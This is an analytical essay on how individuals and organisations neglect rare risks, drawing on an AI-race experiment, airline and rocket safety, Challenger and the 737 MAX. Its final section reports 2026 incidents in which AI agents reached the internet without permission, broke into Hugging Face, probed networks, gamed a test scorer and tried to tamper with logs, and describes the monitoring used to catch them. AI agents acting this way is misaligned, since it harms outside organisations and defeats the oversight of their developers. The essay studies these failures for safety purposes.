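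One way to improve the rule is to ask about the total risk over many decisions instead of the risk of one. Insurance Journal recommends telling homeowners that they have a greater than one in five chance of a flood within 25 years, rather than calling it a "1-in-100-year flood". Both describe the same annual risk, since 1 − 0.99²⁵ is about 22 per cent, but the 25-year figure is harder to dismiss. Similarly, a legislator who would ignore a one-in-a-thousand risk from a single release may take more notice of the 9.5 per cent risk from a hundred releases.

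Legislators can also act while people are still paying attention and pass a rule that remains in force after attention fades. A homeowner who buys flood insurance after a flood may drop it later, but a legal requirement to keep it would still apply. The Office of Financial Research paper found that such mandates increase take-up. The incidents of 2026 may have created a similar opportunity for AI. But people who have just been frightened may ask for too much, and a rule that is hard to change will preserve that mistake. A scheduled review would help, though it would also give developers a chance to weaken the rule in a year without incidents.

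### An experiment on racing to build AI

People can take too much risk for reasons other than misjudging the odds. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they know the risk but have a rival. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and included 338 in their main statistical analysis.

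Each participant first chose one of six gambles, which measured their general willingness to take risks. They then played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a 100-point bonus, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

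The winner of the race could suffer a "setback" that wiped out all of their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent chance of losing those earnings. Players could see their current risk on the screen in every round.

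Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and they expected willingness to take risks to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then added the 10 per cent group and looked for other patterns. Such exploratory findings are less reliable, because researchers who look for many patterns will find some by chance.

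| Question | Registered in advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did a 90 per cent maximum make people safer than 60? | Yes | No: 56 per cent of choices were unsafe in both groups |
| Did willingness to take risks predict unsafe choices? | Yes | No |
| Did people take more risk with a 10 per cent maximum? | No | Yes: 64 per cent of choices were unsafe |
| Did a rival's unsafe move predict an unsafe choice in the next round? | No | Yes in the main analysis: it roughly doubled the odds |
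| Did falling behind predict unsafe choices? | No | Only in some versions of the analysis |

The finding about the rival's last move is the stronger of the two about competition. It held in every version of the main analysis that included the rival's last move, but it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance in the model the researchers had registered to test risk preferences. That model allows for some pairs being generally less safe than others, and those differences may explain part of the link.

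The result about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is fragile. It was significant in only one version of the main analysis, and only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. In simpler versions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. The researchers also caution that their results show associations and don't establish what caused a player's choice. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that people would have played more safely without one.

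A player who understands the odds perfectly can have a good reason to take some risk in this game. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the race lasts nine rounds, which is its expected length. If both players always choose safe development, they tie and get 59 points each. If one player makes a single unsafe move while the other always chooses safe development, the first player wins by half a step. That player's chance of a setback is one ninth of 90 per cent, or 10 per cent, so the player expects about 99 points.

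The experiment does not test the first premise of the behavioural argument, because players were told the risks, most of the risks were far larger than one in a thousand, and a setback harmed only the winner. But it does bear on how much a remedy for bias could achieve. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest showing policymakers graphs of probabilities, letting people draw sample outcomes to get a feel for the odds, and having teams write down several possible dangers before they choose what to work on. These measures are cheap and could help an executive who treats a small risk as zero, but they would do much less for one who understands the risk and is responding to a rival.

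Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, for example through monitoring or credible commitments to safe development. They did not test these measures, but could do so by running the same race with a limit on unsafe moves that neither player could lift.

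## Do organisations with incident records make the same mistake?

The students in the button-pressing experiments knew only what they had seen themselves. A company also has files, safety specialists, written procedures and news of its rivals' accidents, so it may avoid their mistake. But budgets, layers of management and staff turnover can lead it to neglect a danger that many of its employees take seriously.

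### What changes when an organisation decides

Shared records directly address the small samples that caused much of the neglect in the experiments. If 20 managers each made 50 decisions with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, wrote down what happened and read each other's reports, each would know the results of 1,000 decisions, including about ten disasters. Pooling helps much less with rarer events. If the chance were one in 100,000, the same 1,000 decisions would have a 99 per cent chance of including no disasters.

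Groups may also think harder than individuals about what they have seen. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002), a study of airline safety, cites research on small groups whose members had different information. These groups argued constructively and deliberated more, which tended to improve their work on complex tasks.

Specialists can study dangers that have not yet caused a loss, but their estimates may be too low as well. New rockets have failed on their early flights significantly more often than formal risk assessments predicted, according to the NASA paper *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. Companies also don't always learn from each other's experience. Haunschild and Sullivan note that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but Air France had not made them when one of its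 Concordes crashed in 2000.

Managers in an organisation also have other reasons to neglect a rare danger. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who points out that managers usually hold a post for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. This makes it hard to hold them accountable for preventing very rare accidents. A manager may therefore know the odds and still spend the safety budget on something else. The evidence that money troubles make companies less safe is mixed, at least for airlines. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines had more accidents, but Haunschild and Sullivan did not find this effect in later data.

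A warning can also get lost between the engineer who notices a problem and the executive who could act on it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. The division of labour and the reporting lines can keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody hides it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Operators there were used to handling small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. When several faults occurred together, the operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor.

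### Learning from failed rockets

The management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied rocket launches, which fail fairly often and usually in public. Their paper, *Failing to Learn?* (2010), concludes that organisations learn more from failures than from successes. They examined more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations with past failures were less likely to fail later.

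The lessons of failure also lasted longer. Madsen and Desai estimated that, after a year, organisations still had 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, organisations would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and would lose 96 per cent of what they learned from a success in three.

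NASA's response to loose foam insulation on the space shuttle fits this pattern. In 2002 a piece of foam broke off during the launch of *Atlantis* and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). In January 2003 foam broke off again during the launch of *Columbia*, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. NASA could have studied the same fault after the *Atlantis* launch.

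However, the statistics behind such findings may exaggerate how much organisations learn. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests the usual method, which predicts each failure from the number of earlier successes and failures, on random data with a constant failure rate of 1 per cent. These data contained no learning, yet the method would have wrongly found an effect in more than 99 per cent of 1,000 data sets.

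The error comes from how the method groups the data. Suppose someone divides a random series of launches into stretches that each end with a failure. The failure always comes when the count of successes in its stretch is highest, so successes seem to make failure more likely. But the overall failure rate isn't rising, so the method can fit the data only if past failures appear to make new ones rarer.

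The same paper applies a better method to nearly 112,000 American liver transplants. When a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same hospital was about 70 per cent more likely to die that soon, though the estimate is imprecise. If hospitals learned quickly from a death, the next patient should have been safer. The result is evidence only against rapid learning, because transplants at a hospital were about nine days apart on average, and changes that took a year to make would not show up.

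*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that used a version of the usual method, but says that the problem does not necessarily refute those studies. Madsen and Desai's figures are therefore best treated as uncertain. Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024) report in *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* that more than 5 per cent of orbital launches across the industry still fail, a rate that has not improved significantly in fifty years. Individual organisations could still have been learning if new companies and new rockets kept raising the industry's failure rate again.

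### Airlines and the causes of accidents

Airlines have far more experience to draw on. Haunschild and Sullivan used accidents and less serious incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997 to study whether airlines learned more when their accidents had many different causes or the same few. The average airline had about 4.1 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures.

| Difference between airlines (one standard deviation) | Change in later accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures |
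|---|---|
| More earlier accidents and incidents | About 0.2 fewer |
| More varied causes within each one | 0.9 fewer |
| More varied causes across all of them | 1.7 fewer |

The variety of causes therefore mattered much more than the number of accidents. An airline executive told the researchers about two accidents within a year that seemed unrelated. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. When the airline looked more closely, it found that in both cases people were hurrying because the company put so much emphasis on leaving on time. If two pilots had skipped de-icing, the airline might have just blamed the pilots.

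The airlines learned surprisingly little from repeated mistakes. Accidents with a particular cause generally did not reduce later accidents with that cause, except when each accident had only one cause. The benefit of variety was also mostly limited to airlines with few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn from the rest of the industry instead.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* also includes this study in its warning, but the criticism probably applies less strongly to it. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the previous three years' accidents, and their main result concerns the causes of accidents, not their number. Causes and number are hard to separate completely, since airlines with more accidents also tended to have more varied ones.

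### When a near miss looks like a success

A failed launch is obvious, but someone has to recognise a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers often class near misses as successes and then feel safer, even if the calculated risk is the same.

How people describe a near miss to themselves also affects how much risk they take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards such as a hurricane and a storm approaching an oil rig. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves. Both descriptions are true, so the writer of a safety report can alter a decision just by choosing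 one of them.

This mistake might be limited to individuals reading short scenarios, so Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied airlines in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*. Airlines improved their safety after accidents, both their own and other airlines', according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). But they learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious. They paid more attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused crashes before, than to events such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016).

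An airline can't investigate everything equally, and it makes sense to start with the faults that have already killed people. But this order fails for new kinds of accident, which are what a frontier developer has to worry about. Madsen thinks airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, which also makes them an unusually favourable case. He suggested that they look again at events they once considered unacceptable but now see often.

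### Lessons that fade

Even a serious failure may change an organisation only for a while. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler developed this idea from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). Of the 146 companies studied, 48 had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Such an error might have forced a company to withdraw a drug or add a prominent safety warning to its label.

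After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more articles about new clinical trials. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from innovation to safety. The extra caution then declined, much as demand for flood insurance falls in the years after a flood. Possible reasons include staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, pressure from investors and a long period without errors.

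Patents and trials measure where a company puts its effort, not how safe its drugs are. A company might also run fewer extra tests because it has found and fixed the problem. But the pattern suggests that an organisation can come to neglect a danger in a way that has no equivalent in the button-pressing experiments, because most of the people who remember a disaster can leave while the record of it stays in the files.

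### *Challenger*: 24 flights without a loss

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets after the rubber O-rings failed to seal it. Shuttles had flown 24 times before without a loss.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

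Twenty-four safe flights could give little support to the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. If each flight has an independent probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest risk still reasonably compatible with the record, which is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. For 24 flights, the shortcut gives 12.5 per cent, and the exact figure is 11.7 per cent. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

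The rule gives an upper limit, so the true risk could still have been tiny, but the flights gave almost no help in deciding between the engineers' estimate and the managers'. If the engineers were right about 1 in 100, there was a 79 per cent chance of getting through 24 flights safely, and if the managers were right, a safe record was almost certain. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two of them in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

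NASA had more informative evidence in the used boosters, which it recovered from the sea. The commission counted seven flights on which hot gas had damaged the O-rings in these joints. If the managers' figure had been right, such damage could have led to a loss on at most one in about 29,000 damaged flights (7/24 ÷ 1/100,000). Seven damaged flights without a loss were far too few to show that. By the exact version of the rule of three, which suits such a small number, they were compatible with a loss on one damaged flight in three.

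The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing. They had seen some of the worst damage after the coldest launch. But the discussion concentrated on flights with damage, and some of those had taken place in warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission added the flights without damage:

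| Temperature at the joint | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was 0.3 per cent. The coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F, far warmer than the forecast for *Challenger*. The rule of three applies only if the next flight is like the earlier ones, so the limit of about 12 per cent didn't apply that morning either.

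### How the damage came to seem normal

Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger and found a process she called the normalization of deviance, in which a breach of safety norms comes to seem normal because no disaster follows. The boosters' design did not allow for damage to the O-rings. Engineers investigated and documented the damage when they first saw it. Each safe return then made the damage look more acceptable, which made the next flight easier to approve.

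Barkett and colleagues stress that this process can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The managers who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Vaughan's account therefore competes with the explanation based on incentives. Higher penalties would deter managers who knowingly accept a danger because they benefit from it, but would have much less effect on managers who see no serious danger.

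Both explanations involve the pressure to launch on time. NASA managers had once required proof that a flight was safe. After several delays, according to Barkett and colleagues, the people urging caution had to prove that it was unsafe. Thiokol's engineers had worrying data but could not prove that the O-rings would fail. Under the earlier standard, their doubts would have been enough to stop the launch.

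*Challenger* is a persuasive example partly because its outcome is well known. Investigators examine the fault that destroyed a shuttle much more closely than the faults that engineers accepted without harm. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases show how normalization works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar processes in every industry it covered, including oil, nuclear power and health care. Normalization is therefore probably common, but how often it leads to disaster is still unknown.

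### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX is harder for the theory of neglect to explain, because the regulator estimated the danger to be high. The aircraft had a software system, MCAS, that could push its nose down. Boeing designed MCAS for rare situations, then made it more powerful during development while letting it rely on a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane, which crashed, killing 189 people.

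The day before, the same fault had occurred on the same plane, and the crew had regained control with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Indonesian investigators found that the captain's written report mentioned some of the warnings but left out the procedure that had saved the flight. Mechanics worked on the faults he had listed, and the plane flew again the next morning.

After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond to such a fault. In December 2018 the agency estimated that unless the software was corrected, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The agency assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly. A congressional committee published the analysis a year later.

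The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the reminder to control the risk until Boeing finished new software. The risk during those few months would have seemed fairly small. Fifteen crashes over 45 years would be one every three years, and that estimate was for a future fleet of thousands of aircraft, when only a few hundred were in service. But the MAX had already crashed once in its first year and a half, even with so few aircraft flying. A single crash is weak evidence about a rate, but it was a reason to doubt the assumption about the pilots.

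In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after the same kind of fault, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had. The people in charge had a large estimate of the risk and had not treated a rare danger as zero. But they also had a plausible temporary remedy and a fleet that would have been expensive to ground, and they waited for more evidence.

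The FAA was also less independent than its legal powers suggest. Drawing on the congressional investigation, Barkett and colleagues report that Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the work of certifying the MAX, and that FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. An outsider's power to stop an activity will not help much if the outsider relies on the company to say when the activity is dangerous.

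### Experience that carries over, and experience that does not

Trout argues that managers share the biases that lead individuals to underinsure against disasters, but that older companies in mature industries, where people have already seen catastrophes, tend to handle tail risks better. He draws mainly on research into how large companies prepare for disruption. Airlines support the point about older companies. American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86, according to figures reproduced by Haunschild and Sullivan.

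Boeing is an awkward example for Trout because it had five decades of experience with the 737 when it built the MAX, but MCAS had no such history. The early failures of new rockets also suggest that experience with a particular design matters more than a company's age. Frontier developers are young and replace their models every few months. A year without serious harm from one model is therefore weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe, unless the developer can show that the two would fail in the same ways.

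According to Trout, insurers have found a partial substitute for experience. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all reasonably foreseeable losses over a year with 99.5 per cent confidence, so an insurer should fail about once in 200 years. To meet this requirement, insurers have to study disasters that most of their managers have never seen. Their calculations may be wrong, but an outside regulator requires them to be done before a catastrophe happens.

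An organisation can learn a lot from incidents if it records the right things. A count of flights without a crash mostly reassures people, since it looks much the same whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. A record of O-ring damage is more useful, especially if it includes the flights without damage so that engineers can compare them. Haunschild and Sullivan's results suggest that an organisation should also trace each incident to all its causes, because if it stops at the first, it may never discover what several incidents have in common.

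People also have to be willing to report what went wrong. American aviation has an anonymous, no-fault reporting system, and its accident investigators are independent of both the FAA and the airlines and publish their findings in full. Barkett and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for AI. Such arrangements would help with a near miss like Lion Air's, where the people who needed the information never received it. They would not have prevented the *Challenger* disaster, because the engineers had reported the damage and argued against the launch, but managers who wanted to fly had the authority to overrule them.

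## What AI developers did after their 2026 incidents

OpenAI staff saw AI agents misusing an internal system weeks before some of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped part of its training, rebuilt its test systems and adopted stricter rules. In September another of its models got onto the internet without permission. The developers' reports and a few outside reviews include enough dates to check which incidents changed the developers' decisions.

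### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 traces the trouble back to May. During training, the company had unintentionally given some agents tasks that required files from the internet, which they weren't allowed to use. Some of the agents began leaving notes for each other in a shared software library, and the notes grew into a message board that nobody had authorised.

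| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity around this time |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during a cybersecurity test | Staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared library, having already taken control of it | Staff switched it off and began repairs |
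| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated an alert, stopped the test and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, they would have had two weeks to investigate before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. One team had noticed the message board in May and responders had come across it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand its significance. This resembles what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Staff also fixed the flaws the agents had used but did not address the agents' habit of looking for flaws. The agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed.

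OpenAI learned of its part in the attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It discovered its role through an alert triggered by agents attacking its own systems. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

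The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the incident also affected four other services, but does not name them.

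OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. They spent a total of six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary of the same title that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept it and even tried to tamper with logs.

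OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in, but its own training may have encouraged part of this behaviour. Axios reports that some agents earned rewards in training after using methods OpenAI had not intended, including one that broke into a program it was supposed to recreate and copied the answer. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had switched them off to measure the models' full abilities. It had also concentrated its internal monitoring on other work it considered riskier.

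### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped the cybersecurity test on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post, *Path to Astra*.

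During these weeks OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

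Under this rule, anyone who wants the work to continue has to rule out danger. In June, the test had continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. Before *Challenger*, NASA had shifted the burden of proof the other way, onto those who wanted to stop. The new procedure is in effect an internal stopping rule, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it.

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to release a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached "Critical", the most dangerous level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It began releasing the model on 3 September, less than a week after the largest training run restarted, and gave only a small group access to the full cyber capabilities.

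On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce the restart until 23 October.

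The September incident was similar to those in May and July, and it came about a month after OpenAI had announced stricter network controls. OpenAI responded much more firmly than it had in June, when staff let one test continue while agents probed the internal network. In September it stopped most work on its best models, although the breach was smaller.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, gives this as an example of holding a model back to meet safety standards. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

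### What came out late

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role on the day it discovered it, and told the public a day later. It took much longer to disclose other incidents. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contained six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months and a plan for disclosing such cases in future. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, it disclosed that agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

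By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). The notices came from a review of about 50 petabytes of data, which the company expected to take months (Prokerala, *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents*, 2026). OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe case it had found. That attack may well have had a rare combination of causes, but OpenAI's agents evidently acted without authorisation in many other cases.

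Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. The delay still mattered, because an organisation can't close a security hole or replace a stolen password until it knows about the problem. Other developers were also running cybersecurity tests that summer, and a public warning in May or June might have led them to check whether their own agents were staying inside the test environments.

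On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Malicious software made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports.

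ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes these disclosures as a wave of admissions set off by the Hugging Face incident. The other companies may have searched their files after hearing about the incident at OpenAI, or may have found it easier to admit a problem once a rival had done so. If they searched their files for that reason, it would be an example of companies learning from each other's accidents, as Haunschild and Sullivan suspected some airlines did.

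### Learning or normalization

A company that revises its rules after an incident may be learning from it or getting used to the danger. Barkett and colleagues suggest that comparing many revisions of developers' safety policies with the events just before them could partly distinguish the two. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become more precise or stricter. If companies are getting used to the danger, revisions should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched.

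They propose this for written policies, so it gives only rough answers about decisions to stop or restart work. The table applies it to the main decisions of 2026.

| Decision | What came before | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lets a test continue, 27 June | An alert about the agents | Not learning, but no sign of a competitive motive |
| OpenAI resumes tests, 7 July | Two days of repairs | Learning, but too narrow |
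| OpenAI pauses training, July–August | It traces the Hugging Face attack to its agents | Learning |
| OpenAI restarts its largest run and releases Astra, 28 August–3 September | New safeguards, and a flagship model waiting for release | Either |
| OpenAI pauses again, 20 September | A model reaches the internet | Learning |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in safety tests | Learning |
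| OpenAI restarts training, 1 October | It repairs the flaws its agents found | Probably learning |
| Anthropic halts external evaluations, summer | It finds that its models breached three organisations | Learning |
| Anthropic delays training by six weeks, November | By its own account, no particular incident | Neither |

Most of the decisions after 20 July fit learning, since the companies became stricter after receiving alarming information, even though this slowed them down. OpenAI's decisions in June and early July fit it much less well. They don't meet the test for normalization either, because nobody has shown that competition influenced them, but they do resemble the shuttle engineers' growing tolerance of O-ring damage. Staff had seen agents misbehave in May without serious harm, which may have made the same behaviour less alarming in June.

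The release of Astra is the hardest case to judge. OpenAI had added safeguards and restricted the model's most dangerous abilities, which is what a company that had learned from July would do. But it also had a strong commercial reason to release its flagship, and it alone decided that the safeguards were good enough. The timing of the release can't show whether competition drove it, because competitive events are so common. If five developers each released a model every three months, there would be a release about every 18 days, so almost any decision would follow a rival's release within three weeks.

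Whether a developer tightened or loosened its rules is more informative than when it changed them. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, which it justified mainly by what rivals might do, is evidence of normalization on both measures. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A revision that tightened the thresholds and narrowed the clause about less careful rivals would be good evidence of learning, while a wider clause would suggest normalization.

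Barkett and colleagues do not mention outside pressure, another possible motive. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states told it to preserve documents. California sued the company on 16 November. Days later OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. A company under this much scrutiny might become more careful even if its leaders had not changed their minds about the danger.

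That motive could explain the assessments better than it explains the first pauses. OpenAI stopped training the research model a month before the Alabama subpoena, though its lawyers could already have expected trouble. Outside pressure can also teach a company that incidents harm the company itself. But a company that has learned only this would have less reason to act on an incident that outsiders are unlikely to discover.

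### How much the pauses count for

The pauses are the best evidence that developers learn from incidents. The two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, took up 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, a substantial delay in such a close race. OpenAI says it accepted this competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's later proposal for common rules.

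But OpenAI had no choice about part of that delay. Agents had taken control of some of its research infrastructure, and OpenAI had to rebuild those systems before it could safely use them again, as any company would after a break-in by human hackers. Smaller training runs also continued in August. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because the model was finished and nothing physically prevented OpenAI from going ahead.

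OpenAI also changed how it handled security more generally after July. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, cites five people who say that staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board since before late 2022. Some thought that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. As has happened in other industries, one public failure achieved more than years of warnings, although the staff had worried mainly about outsiders stealing OpenAI's secrets, not about models escaping.

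Sceptics can argue that OpenAI learned something, but too little. A model reached the internet 23 days after the largest training run restarted. The September pause then lasted only 11 days, although OpenAI's own agents had just found several ways out of its systems. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, which is much less reassuring about difficult escapes than about easy ones.

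Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported in October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

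OpenAI may have learned even though it had another incident in September. Better monitoring catches breaches that might previously have gone unnoticed, so a company can become safer while its list of known incidents grows. OpenAI also reacted to a small breach in September as it had earlier reacted only to a large one. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious. OpenAI's behaviour before July fits that pattern, but its behaviour in September was better. It is too early to tell whether this will last, because drug companies' extra caution after a serious error faded over the following years, and OpenAI has had only a few months.

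### Who writes the record

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the AI developers involved. They decide what to search for, what counts as an incident and when to publish. The attack on Hugging Face is an exception, because the victim noticed it and announced it first, but nobody knows how many other victims have failed to notice an attack.

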